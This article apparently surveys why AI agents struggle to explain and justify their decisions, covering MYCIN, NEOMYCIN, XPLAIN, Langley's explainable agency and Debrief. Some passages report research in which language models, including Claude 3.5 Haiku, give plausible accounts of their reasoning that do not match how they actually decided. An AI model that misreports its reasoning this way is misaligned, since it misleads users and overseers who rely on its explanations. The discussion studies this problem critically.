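# Why it is hard for AI agents to explain and justify their decisions

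## What is an agent asked for when it is asked to explain itself?

An artificial agent is a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of goals, such as a delivery robot, a self-driving car or a program that books flights for a customer. Explainable agency is the ability of such a system to give the reasons for its actions when asked. An agent can act well without this ability, because the computation that picks a good action doesn't have to produce anything a person could read as a reason.

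*Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that has swerved into another car. When someone asks why, the car should answer that this was the only way to avoid hitting an unexpected jaywalker. To give that answer truthfully, the car must have detected the pedestrian and compared the swerve with other manoeuvres, and something in its design must treat an injured person as worse than a damaged car. The person asking also assumes that the car actually went through this process before it swerved. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) summarises the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's theory that an explanation always answers a why-question comparing two or more possibilities. In this example, the question is why the car swerved instead of braking.

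### Explanation, justification and rationalisation

An explanation is an account of what led a system to a decision, given to someone who asked. For example, a self-driving car might explain a swerve by saying that its sensors detected a person in the lane, that it was too close to stop in time, and that of the manoeuvres its software compared, only the swerve missed the person.

A justification is an account of why a decision was reasonable, by the principles of a field or the norms of society. One justification of the swerve is that hitting a car does less harm than hitting a pedestrian, which would hold even if the car had swerved because of a faulty sensor. Langley also gives the example of a man who speeds, runs red lights and drives on the pavement to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, and afterwards says that he thought his friend's life was in danger. His defence rests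 almost entirely on a norm that he put above the ones he broke.

In medicine, explanations are more often held to a professional standard than a social one. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) describes informal trials in which medical students and fellows asked questions aloud while using a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. Some asked how the program had calculated a figure. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose, and Swartout himself had to explain that surgery was coming up, which can make a patient more sensitive to the drug. He concluded that a program may be able to describe what it did but not explain why that was reasonable.

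Authors disagree about how explaining differs from justifying. Swartout separates the two, but Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, uses the verbs as synonyms, noting that he means making something clear more than vindicating it. Rosenfeld and Richardson distinguish them more sharply than Swartout does. For them, a justification tells the user why to accept a decision and needs no connection to the logic that produced the decision, so even a system whose workings nobody can interpret can offer one. Langley would disagree, because his justified agent has to follow society's norms and explain its activities in those terms, which means that the norms it cites must have influenced its choice of plan.

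There is also some doubt about how much a justification proves. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that in the 1970s he and his colleagues saw the justification of a medical rule as objective documentation of why it was correct. By 1993 he saw it as a design rationale written after the fact, which helps later readers understand why someone wrote the rule and improve it, but does not prove the rule correct.

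A rationalisation is a plausible account that does not reflect what produced the decision. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the sum with memorised facts about the final digits. When asked how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. The sum was right, but a reader who saw only the text would have had no reason to suspect that the explanation was wrong.

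Langley argues that rationalisations should not count as explanations, and that an explanation must give real insight into why the agent acted. He concludes that agents should be designed from the start to make decisions in ways that are transparent and easy to communicate. Taken literally, this rule excludes most systems that learn their behaviour from large amounts of data.

### Faithful and plausible accounts

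*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. The survey *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the example of a program that recognises cats. An explanation that mentions whiskers and a tail is plausible, but it is not faithful if the program relied on unrelated texture patterns. Conversely, a complete printout of the program's arithmetic would be faithful, but almost nobody would find it convincing.

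Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of the prediction. If the judge believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

People cannot tell by inspecting an explanation whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. An explanation that helps its users is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as its supposed reasons. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon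 make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights carry no information about how the system decided.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
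- A model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations should then not change sharply between nearly identical cases.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. A tester can then delete the words that an explanation marks as important and see whether the decision changes.

All three assumptions are open to question. The addition example is a problem for the first, because carrying the one and estimating the total are different processes that give the same sums. Jacovi and Goldberg do not argue that the assumptions are true. They expect every method to fail on some inputs, since an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so loses information. They propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs, instead of classifying it as faithful or unfaithful. A recent thesis, *Enhancing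 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

### The systems that have to explain themselves

How an agent makes decisions determines what it could truthfully report about them. A rule-based expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if/then rules and links them to reach a recommendation. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on infections, had a rule that if an organism is a gram-negative, anaerobic rod, its genus may be bacteroides, with a weight of 0.6. Such a program can at least display the rules it applied.

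A plan is a sequence of actions that an agent works out in advance to reach a goal. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2022) calls agents that plan "deliberative". These agents hold an internal model of the world and predict the results of their actions. "Reactive" agents need no such model and respond directly to what they sense, choosing one action at a time. They follow a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Many policies come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually changes its policy to collect more reward.

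A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of values that training adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody writes these values by hand and no single value corresponds to a reason, which is why Sado and colleagues describe these systems as black boxes. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a booking system.

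Many language models write out intermediate steps as they work towards an answer. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, warn that this text, called the chain of thought, is the model's own report of its reasoning and may be persuasive while misrepresenting what drove the decision. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TriEx*, had language-model agents play strategic games with hidden information, and collected their stated reasons for each move along with their beliefs about opponents. They found systematic mismatches between what the agents said, believed and did. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls the explanations that language models give of themselves plausible by default.

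### Explainable agency

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, introduced the term for agents that receive instructions, carry them out with little or no interaction and account for themselves afterwards. Their example is a robot that plans and carries out a military mission, then attends a debriefing, where it gives a summary report and answers a supervisor's questions. They require four abilities of it:

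- It can explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected of each, and why it preferred the one it chose.
- It can report the actions it carried out, in more or less detail as the occasion requires, and relate them to its goals, inferences and plans.
- It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. On request it can also suggest what would have been better in hindsight, or say what it would have done in other circumstances.
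- It can put all this in human concepts, such as beliefs, goals and familiar activities, whatever internal notation it uses.

This is a wider task than most research on opaque models has taken on. The book *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice* contrasts it with interpretable machine learning, which typically gives an expert some insight into a learned model. The definition also fits some agents much better than others. Langley and colleagues assume an agent that searches for a plan and then follows it, but a purely reactive agent has no plan to depart from and may never have compared alternatives in a form it could report.

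Langley and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could have all four abilities and still explain itself badly, so they suggest judging explanations by how clear and suitable people rate them, how much people trust the agent, and how well people predict its later behaviour. These measures fit poorly with Langley's own ban on rationalisation. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, ratings measure plausibility, and a skilled rationaliser would score well on them. The prediction test is harder to pass with an explanation that is only plausible, but someone may predict correctly what an agent will do while being mistaken about why.

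Langley and colleagues say that explaining a long activity seems far harder than explaining individual choices as they arise, which is what a product recommender does. They offer little argument for this, but the four abilities suggest why. By the time of the debriefing, the situation in which the robot made a choice has passed. A late choice may make sense only in light of an earlier one, or of a plan the robot has since abandoned. To summarize several hours, the robot also has to leave out most of what happened, so it must decide what mattered.

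Chaduvula and colleagues make the same point about language-model agents. Explaining a single prediction means explaining one output *y* = *f*(*x*), while explaining an agent's behavior means explaining a trajectory (*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *s*ₜ), where *s* is the agent's internal state at each step, *a* is its action and *o* is what it then observed. They examined an agent's logs from 50 airline customer-service tasks, using a second language model to flag various kinds of error. Judging from their percentages, the agent lost track of the state of the task in 16 runs and succeeded in 6 of them, compared with 25 of the other 34. When it lost track and failed, the early steps looked reasonable, but inconsistencies built up until a late action could not be corrected, so explaining that action alone would miss the cause.

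The evidence is limited because the sample is small and a single model assigned the flags. The percentages also imply 31 successful runs, but the paper reports 28, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

### What explaining can add to deciding

Explaining a decision can take more than choosing well. It can take more knowledge, because the reasons a rule is sound may lie outside the rule. Clancey reports that physicians very often could not say why rules they believed and followed were correct. Explaining can also take memory, since an agent that keeps only its final choice cannot later say what it rejected. And it can take extra computation, as when the agent has to work out what it would have done had the jaywalker not been there.

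The agent also needs a model of the listener. Any causal account can always be made more detailed, and Clancey observes that the right level of detail depends on what the listener already knows and wants the explanation for. Finally, a system that learned to act may need separate training to explain, and this is where plausibility can most easily replace faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg note that training a text generator on examples of explanations does not guarantee that its own explanations will be faithful.

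## What must a system know to justify a decision that it need not know to make it?

Researchers who built medical expert systems in the 1970s and early 1980s learned how much extra knowledge it can take to justify a decision. These programs gave good advice and could display every rule behind it, but they could not explain to a physician or student why a rule made medical sense.

### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

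MYCIN, which advises on infections, works backwards from a goal. To find which organism is causing a patient's meningitis, it collects the rules with conclusions about the organism and checks whether their conditions hold. If it cannot yet confirm a condition, it makes that condition a new goal and pursues it through other rules or by asking the physician. Rule 543, the steroids rule, has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. When all four hold, MYCIN counts them as evidence for *E. coli* (with a weight of 0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

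*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN prompts a physician to enter whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The physician types WHY, and MYCIN prints that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed, along with the rule that connects the two. A second WHY moves one step up the chain, to a rule that if a patient is not immunosuppressed, the patient has not received corticosteroids. A third WHY reaches Rule 543, which MYCIN prints with three of its conditions marked as already established and the one about steroids still open. Typing HOW moves down the chain, and MYCIN lists the rules that established a fact or states that the physician supplied it.

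To answer such questions, MYCIN keeps a record that *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) calls a history tree. Each node is a goal and records the question the program asked or the rules it tried, whether each rule succeeded, and why any rule failed. This lets MYCIN answer some questions about what it did not do, by finding the rules that would have produced a conclusion and reporting what blocked them. The builders wrote all the rules from 60 basic functions and gave each function an English template. The program can therefore translate any rule into English, including new ones, and nobody has to write explanatory text that might later no longer match the rules.

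These answers are faithful because the tree records what the program did, but they cover very little. According to Clancey, MYCIN interprets WHY as a request for the rule in which the current goal appears and the goal about which that rule draws a conclusion. Randall Davis, who developed the explanation facility, had already pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer WHY in any other sense.

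### What the rules left out

The gap became obvious when Clancey built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule is not to prescribe tetracycline to a patient under 8. The drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, and people don't want black teeth. MYCIN can apply the rule correctly without knowing either the biological fact or the social one, because it only has to compare the patient's age with 8, but a student who asks why the rule is correct needs to know both.

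MYCIN also could not explain the order in which it did things. Sometimes the order had no reason. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so it came to Rule 535, on alcoholism, before Rule 543, on steroids. In other cases the rule's author had a good reason but expressed it only through the layout of the rule. Rule 543 tests for meningitis before bacterial meningitis because the author was working from general diseases to specific ones. Rule 535 tests whether the patient is over 17 before it tests for alcoholism, so that the program does not ask whether a small child drinks. MYCIN followed both orderings without representing their purpose, and its knowledge base did not even include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

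Some rules need little justification. Clancey sorts MYCIN's rules by what would justify them: the identifying properties of an organism, a cause, an ordinary fact about the world (male patients are not pregnant) or a medical definition. Naming the property, fact or definition is usually enough. But to make a causal rule intelligible, someone has to describe at least part of the disease process it depends on.

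The knowledge that justifies a routine decision is often needed to make an unusual one, so a system can do without it only as long as its cases stay ordinary. Clancey points out that a physician who knows why the tetracycline rule exists also knows when to break it, since discoloured teeth matter less than an infection that might kill the child. He also describes an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. Patients normally caught the organism by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but this time unusual winds had carried it to them. A physician who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of these cases, but a program that held only the usual associations could not.

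### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey concluded that three kinds of knowledge were missing from MYCIN's rules, and used the steroids rule to illustrate them:

- Strategy is the plan that determines which goals and hypotheses to pursue, and in what order. A physician asks about steroids as part of a general effort to find factors that widen the range of possible diagnoses.
- Structure is the set of categories through which the plan reaches particular medical facts. Taking steroids is one way of being a compromised host, and the organisms in the rule's conclusion are gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis.
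- Support is the reason the rule holds. Steroids impair the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by organisms that normally live in the body.

Clancey found that a satisfying explanation more often moves to general ideas and back to specifics than into finer detail, such as the chemistry of the immune system. His example is a rule that links a white blood cell count below 2.5 units to three bacteria. He explains that a low count indicates leukopenia, a form of immunosuppression, which makes the patient a compromised host. Compromised hosts get infections from organisms already in the body, which include gram-negative rods, and the three bacteria are gram-negative rods. The listener already thinks of infection as an invasion that the body fights off, so the explanation only has to connect the blood count to that idea.

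A small demonstration program applied this to MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It restated each rule as one or more steps in a standard story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule linking alcoholism to the bacterium *Diplococcus*, it printed that alcoholics breathe in their own secretions, which lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs. It added that alcoholism lowers resistance to infection. The reader still had to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat and can travel through the blood from the lungs to the brain's lining.

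Clancey argues against rewriting the rules in terms of these causal steps, even if the steps make the rules intelligible and one body of knowledge could then serve for both deciding and justifying. A physician often cannot confirm where an organism entered the body, and instead infers it from the diagnosis. Experts go straight from observations to likely conclusions, and a student who tried to reason through the full causal model every time would be slow. Clancey recommends separating strategy and structure from the rules and representing each explicitly. The system has to store support alongside the rules as a partly redundant second body of knowledge, mainly to justify its decisions and handle exceptions.

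He also notes that a justification can help people without being true. Teachers long helped medical students remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by telling them that bacteria eat glucose. Biologists have since discredited this account, but it still works as a memory aid. A stored justification's usefulness to students is therefore a poor test of whether it is correct.

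### NEOMYCIN

Clancey and Letsinger (1981) rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN with these needs in mind. They put diseases into an explicit hierarchy of causes and moved facts such as the one about children and alcohol into separate rules. They also took the diagnostic strategy out of the medical rules and wrote it as metarules, which are rules that decide what to consider next. One metarule is to pursue the unusual causes of a hypothesis if it has any. When the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the causes labeled unusual in its disease hierarchy, finds gram-negative rods among them and investigates those. MYCIN repeated one principle, about weighing circumstantial evidence when laboratory evidence also exists, in 40 pairs of rules. NEOMYCIN represents this principle separately, so the program can refer to it.

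*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) reports that the strategy consisted of 30 tasks and 74 metarules, none of which mentioned medicine. In one consultation in the paper, the patient is a 42-year-old woman with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. The program asks whether she has been in hospital recently. When the user types WHY, it answers that it is rounding out the diagnosis by looking generally into her medical history, and that some useful general questions remain. MYCIN gives no comparable answer. In a similar consultation, it asks whether the patient lives in crowded conditions. The first WHY produces the rule about crowding and one bacterium. The second goes straight to a rule about choosing the best treatment, which covers almost the whole consultation.

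The new explanations described strategy much better, but some kinds of knowledge were still missing. NEOMYCIN could not explain the order of its metarules or justify them. Clancey wrote in 1983 that none of the expert systems he had compared represented support knowledge. Trials of NEOMYCIN's explanations also suggested that people had to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of the strategy.

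Clancey reports that untangling MYCIN's rules took many hours of consultation with the people who had written them, and he worried that the method turns an expert into "a taxonomist of his or her own knowledge". Hasling and her colleagues found that any control logic left in ordinary program code produced a gap in the explanations. To close such gaps, they had to rewrite two low-level functions as tasks and metarules.

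Explicit reasons can also make a program less flexible. In his 1993 notes, Clancey describes a NEOMYCIN metarule for asking a general question before a specific one. A designer could replace it with the conditions that make it sensible, such as the physician being in a hurry and the specific finding being rare. The program would then need to know how common each finding is and whether the physician is in a hurry. It would also stop asking general questions in situations the designer had not foreseen, even where they would be useful.

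### XPLAIN and the digitalis adviser

William Swartout, then at MIT, took a different approach to the same problem while working on the digitalis adviser described earlier. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but the helpful dose is close to the poisonous one, and some patients are more sensitive than others. The drug can increase automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Several pacemakers firing at once can cause ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous abnormal rhythm. High calcium or low potassium in the blood also increases automaticity, so a patient with either should receive less digitalis.

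*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) reports a third type of question from Swartout's 1979 trials, in addition to those about how the program had calculated something and why its advice was reasonable. Users were sometimes unsure what the program was asking them. One user, asked whether the patient's renal function was stable, wondered whether abnormal but unchanging function counted as stable. Swartout did not formally analyze the recordings, so the trials show that these questions arise but not how often.

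The old adviser could answer only questions about its method, which it did by translating its code into English. Asked about calcium, it reported that if the level was above 10, or if the patient was receiving intravenous calcium, it set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added the condition to a list of reasons for the reduction. It could not mention automaticity, because the concept appeared nowhere in its code. Some of its output described only bookkeeping, such as moving a condition from one list to another, and was more likely to confuse a physician than to help. Swartout compares such a program to a cook who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

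Programmers know the reasons for their code while they write it, but the finished code does not contain those reasons. Swartout therefore built XPLAIN, in which an automatic program writer produces the adviser and records how it did so. The program writer draws on two separate bodies of knowledge.

The domain model contains facts about causes but nothing about what anyone should do. In simplified form, its facts are that more digitalis, more calcium and less potassium each increase automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation. Swartout likens the model to what medical students learn in lectures during their first two years.

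The domain principles contain methods, which he compares to what students pick up afterwards by watching experienced doctors. One principle has three parts. Its goal is to anticipate a drug's toxicity. Its "domain rationale" is a pattern to look for in the domain model, in which a finding and too much of the drug both cause the same dangerous change. Its method is to reduce the dose if the patient has the finding and otherwise leave it unchanged. The principle isn't specific to one drug, so in theory it would also work with a model of a different one.

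The program writer starts with the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity. It finds the principle for that goal, searches the domain model for the principle's pattern, and finds matches for high calcium and low potassium. For each match, it writes a step that checks for the finding and reduces the dose if it is present.

It then has to settle what the program should do when a patient has both. Another principle allows it to make one reduction after the other, under certain conditions. Neither finding may cause the other, since the program would then reduce the dose twice for one underlying problem, and their effects must at least add up. There is also a constraint on the arithmetic. Subtracting a fixed amount for each finding could produce a negative dose, so the writer chooses to multiply by a constant below 1 each time. For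 an initial dose *D* and findings with constants *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ, the adjusted dose is

*D*′ = *D* × *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ,

which is positive whenever *D* and the constants are.

The writer continues until it reaches basic operations such as multiplication. It stores the whole tree of goals, from administering digitalis down to these operations. Swartout calls this tree the refinement structure.

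In one example, a patient has a serum calcium of 13 and no other sensitivity. Since 13 exceeds the threshold of 11, the program multiplies the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 and gets 0.20. XPLAIN can both report this arithmetic and justify it. When the program asks for the patient's calcium and the user types "why?", XPLAIN finds the current step in the refinement structure, moves up to the goal it serves, and describes the match that produced it. It explains that it is anticipating digitalis toxicity, that high calcium increases automaticity just as digitalis does, and that it therefore reduces the dose when calcium is high. It leaves out bookkeeping steps because the principles mark which steps would interest a physician.

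This justification accurately describes how the program came to be written. Like the old adviser, the finished one does not consult the causal model when it treats a patient, so deleting the model would not change the reduction. But the reduction does come from the model, whereas an explanation that a programmer writes by hand and attaches to the code might not give the real source of the decision.

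The causal links in XPLAIN's model have no numerical weights, so the developer has to supply any that a program needs. XPLAIN can therefore explain why high calcium calls for a lower dose, but not why the constant should be 0.8 rather than 0.75.

### How well do Swartout's claims hold up?

Swartout first planned to write the records of the program's design by hand because he thought automatic programming would be too hard. He came to believe that once a system knows enough to explain a program from an understanding of it, getting the system to write the program is not much harder. He thought the main difficulty in both tasks was finding a way to represent the knowledge.

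He presents this as a conjecture, and the evidence for it is thin. Writing the program may have seemed easy partly because XPLAIN avoided several of the hard parts of automatic programming, including choosing between implementations, recovering from dead ends and making programs efficient. But when Swartout extended the system to assess whether a patient already showed signs of poisoning, he had to add new facts and principles but did not have to change the program writer's algorithm. This suggests that knowledge was the larger part of the work, at least within one small area of medicine.

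Swartout also considers whether a system could analyse a finished program and work out the principles behind it. Such a system could explain programs whose authors never thought about explanation. But Swartout argues that it would need facts and principles of about the same size and scope as XPLAIN's. It would also have to infer the reasons from the code, and a piece of code may fit more than one reason. Swartout did not build such an analyser to compare, but Clancey's experience gives the argument some support. Clancey could read MYCIN's rules but still needed their authors to say what many of the clauses were for. The argument also matters for reconstructive explanation, in which a separate process works out the reasons after a decision.

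Swartout's best evidence that the exercise is worthwhile is an error it exposed. The old adviser assumed that myxedema, a disease caused by low thyroid function, makes patients more sensitive to digitalis, and multiplied the dose by 0.67 when it was present. In the new system, the principle for combining reductions required the effects of the findings to be additive, and myxedema did not meet that requirement. Swartout and his colleagues went back to the medical literature and learned that myxedema does not increase sensitivity. It slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates. Myxedema therefore belongs in the part of the program that calculates how fast the body gets rid of the drug.

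The old program was right to lower the dose of digitalis for patients with myxedema, so physicians who saw only its recommendations would have had little reason to object. Its reason for lowering the dose was wrong, and the mistake came to light because someone had to state that reason. This is a single case, however, and finding the mistake depended on people checking the literature. If a wrong causal claim had met all the constraints, it would have gone into the domain model, and XPLAIN would have repeated it as a justification.

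Swartout's summary says that XPLAIN had rebuilt major portions of the adviser. Its domain model and principles could produce the examples in the paper and others much like them. The new system checked for three sensitivities where the old one had checked for six, although he now considered two of the six, thyroid function and advanced age, to be misclassified. He had yet to write the parts that gather data, adjust the dose after assessing whether the patient is improving, and model how the body removes digitalis. XPLAIN therefore did not yet have the calculation in which myxedema belonged. Swartout expected no major conceptual obstacles in the remaining work. He supports his claim that the explanations are better by comparing sample texts side by side rather than by testing them on physicians.

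### The Explainable Expert Systems project

A later project at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute developed these ideas further. Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, argues that earlier programs produced poor explanations because they mixed different kinds of knowledge, kept no record of their design, and could not take part in a dialogue. The project's framework again derives specific actions from general principles and domain facts, and records each derivation.

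Its example system advises people on improving Lisp programs. A conventional adviser might simply have a rule to replace the command `setq` with `setf`. The project's system derives this advice from general principles and a domain model, which it can also use to justify the advice. One of its principles is that to improve some characteristic of a program, one should apply changes that improve that characteristic. The domain model defines a change that improves maintainability as one whose replacement has a more general use than the original. According to the model, `setq` assigns values to simple variables, while `setf` can assign them to a broader class of storage locations, so replacing `setq` with `setf` improves maintainability.

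When no method fits a goal directly, the system looks for an equivalent goal. For example, it can split the task of applying changes into applying those that affect one expression and applying those that affect several places at once. It can do this because the domain model states that these two groups cover all changes. The system also records this step so it can later explain how a narrow action serves a broad aim.

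Paris concedes that some readers may not agree that `setf` makes programs easier to maintain. She argues that seeing the rationale is especially important for them, because it shows why the system recommended `setf`. Given only the rule, a user could only accept or reject the advice. A user who learns that the advice depends on generality can accept that `setf` is more general and still dispute that general commands are easier to maintain.

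A chain of justification still has to end somewhere. The system can derive a recommendation from the principles and definitions people gave it, but the record of that derivation does not include reasons for accepting them. Paris calls capturing a system's complete design rationale "a daunting task", and the project concentrated on how general principles had led to particular actions.

### Reasons that the expert may never have had

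Swartout and Clancey disagree about where the missing reasons come from. Swartout assumes that a program's designers work through the relevant reasoning when they create it, so the task is to record that reasoning before it is lost. Clancey doubts that such reasoning always exists. He had found that physicians often cannot justify rules they follow. When they do offer reasons, he adds, these come too slowly and tentatively to be steps they consciously followed. In his view, many of MYCIN's rules are patterns that evolved to deal with ordinary cases. The expert's underlying causal theory may be incomplete, or the expert may never have learned one.

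If Clancey is right, interviewing an expert can produce an accurate justification that played no part in forming the expert's rule. XPLAIN avoids this problem because its program writer derives each step from the stored model. But while this derivation justifies the new program's steps, it does not show that physicians who reduce the dose in the same circumstances do so for the same reason.

In his 1993 notes, Clancey defended his earlier division into strategy, structure and support, though he regretted having called strategy "domain-independent" when he meant only that it was general across domains. He now saw justifications as design rationales, and added that people can construct any number of them for or against a representation as circumstances change. He wanted a justification to record what was wrong with the previous version of a model and how people had been using it.

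On this view, a record like XPLAIN's is useful mainly because it tells a maintainer which principle to reconsider when the medicine changes.

### Justification by social norms

The medical programs justified their advice by the principles of a profession. Agents that act in public also have to justify their actions by society's norms. To defend himself, the man who broke traffic laws to get his friend to hospital has to know not only how to drive there quickly but also which laws and customs he broke and that saving a life takes priority over them. He also has to have weighed these against each other.

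Langley hypothesizes that an artificial agent that can explain its activities and follow norms will also be able to justify itself by those norms, without any further machinery. He reasons that an agent can store norms in much the same way as its other goals. For example, it would treat a rule against driving on the pavement as one more thing to avoid when planning a route. When the agent compares plans, its record of the comparison would then include the norms that each plan would break. The agent could then answer questions about norms with the same mechanism it uses to answer questions about its goals.

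He stresses that this does not follow from the definitions and could turn out to be false. Norms often apply only in certain situations, and they can conflict. Circumstances can make breaking a norm more acceptable without making it any less serious. Some norms are very general, such as not causing needless emotional harm, and an agent that follows them has to reason about what other people believe and feel. Any of these features might require a kind of explanation that ordinary goals do not.

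Langley proposes to test the hypothesis with lesion studies, which compare how a system behaves with and without some of its parts. Researchers would extend an existing agent so that it could explain its past activities and use norms to guide its behaviour. They would first demonstrate each ability separately. Then they would combine the two, without adding a component designed specifically for justification, and see whether the agent could acceptably explain its conduct in terms of norms. If it could not, analysing the failures should show what was missing.

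Langley suggests running such tests in a driving simulator with traffic signals, pedestrians and other vehicles, or in a simulated disaster where agents rescue people from a city. He expects much of the effort to go into inventing situations that require reasoning about norms and questions that prompt agents to give their reasons. The 2019 paper proposes these experiments but reports no results. It cites an earlier robot by Briggs and Scheutz (2015) that explains why it cannot carry out a task, for example because it lacks knowledge or physical ability. That robot does part of what Langley wants, but explaining why one cannot do something is simpler than defending a choice between conflicting norms.

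The older medical systems suggest one way the hypothesis could succeed and still leave people dissatisfied. An agent could obey a speed limit as MYCIN obeyed the tetracycline rule, without representing the harm the limit exists to prevent. It could truthfully say that it slowed down because the law required it, which would satisfy Langley's definition of justified agency. But if the passenger then asked why it should obey the law on an empty road with a dying man in the back seat, the agent would need to know the limit's purpose to answer.

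## What must an agent remember, and can it work out its reasons afterwards?

An agent may have all the knowledge it needs to justify a decision and still be unable to explain it, because by the time someone asks, the situation has changed and the facts it acted on are gone. Langley divides the work of explaining past activity into four steps, most of which an agent could skip if it only had to act well:

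- Generating the content. As it plans and acts, the agent weighs alternatives explicitly, so that there is a comparison to report later. This takes extra computation, especially in a system that would otherwise go straight from what it senses to an action.
- Storing it. The agent saves the options it considered and its reasons for preferring one of them in an episodic memory, which is a memory of particular events. This takes space, and the agent also has to index each record so that it can find it again.
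- Retrieving it. The agent turns a question into a cue that picks out the right records. "Why did you swerve?" has to lead to one moment in an hour's drive.
- Communicating it. The agent selects the parts that answer the question, puts them in terms the listener understands and leaves out the rest.

Langley does not quantify these demands. He notes that earlier research on planning by analogy had dealt with storage, indexing and retrieval, but not for the purpose of letting a system report on itself.

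The memory has to include the options the agent rejected. Suppose someone asks the self-driving car why it swerved instead of braking. A record of the pedestrian and the swerve does not show whether the car considered braking, or what it expected to happen if it braked. The car could calculate now that braking would have failed, but this would be a new calculation, possibly using information the car did not have at the time. It would give the same answer even if the car had never considered braking.

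### Rerunning the decision

Debrief, one of the first systems to explain the behaviour of simulated agents, needs only a small memory because it works out most of the reasons later. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes how it answers questions on behalf of TacAir-Soar, a program that plays a fighter pilot in battlefield simulations. In the paper's example, the pilot is on patrol when an unknown aircraft appears on its radar. A surveillance plane confirms that the aircraft is hostile, and the pilot shoots it down and resumes its patrol.

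Debrief then prints a summary of the mission, and the user can select any statement in it to ask about. When the user asks why the pilot started using its weapons, Debrief lists among the reasons that the pilot had already chosen its interception path. It also gives the alternative that in slightly different circumstances the pilot would have flown closer to the target. The user can then ask why the pilot believed that the rules of engagement allowed it to fire. Debrief gives the reasons that the target was known to be hostile, that the pilot had identified it electronically and that the surveillance plane had confirmed the identification.

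TacAir-Soar runs on Soar, a problem-solving architecture in which if/then rules do all the processing. More than 6,000 rules fire in a typical run, and Debrief does not need a record of them. Instead, a developer gives it a description of the agent's working memory, listing the facts that matter for explanation and how they can change. The developer also marks the kinds of decision that the agent should be able to explain. Whenever the agent makes a marked decision, Debrief saves it along with the facts that have changed since the last one. A typical run produces several hundred of these memory items, and Debrief can reassemble the situation at any marked decision from them. Nobody has to tell it how the agent uses the facts, because it discovers this by experiment:

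1. Debrief rebuilds the situation and copies it into a simulation with no connection to the aircraft's sensors or controls.
2. It runs the agent's own decision procedure to check that the agent makes the same choice again. This may fail because Debrief saves the situation just after the choice, when the agent may already have changed something. In that case it looks for a state between the saved situation and the one before it in which the agent does make the choice.
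3. It removes one fact and runs the decision again. If the agent now chooses something else, the fact mattered. Debrief also notes the new choice, which is how it can tell the user what the pilot might have done instead.
4. If the fact is a complex one, such as the enemy aircraft with all its properties, Debrief removes each property in turn.

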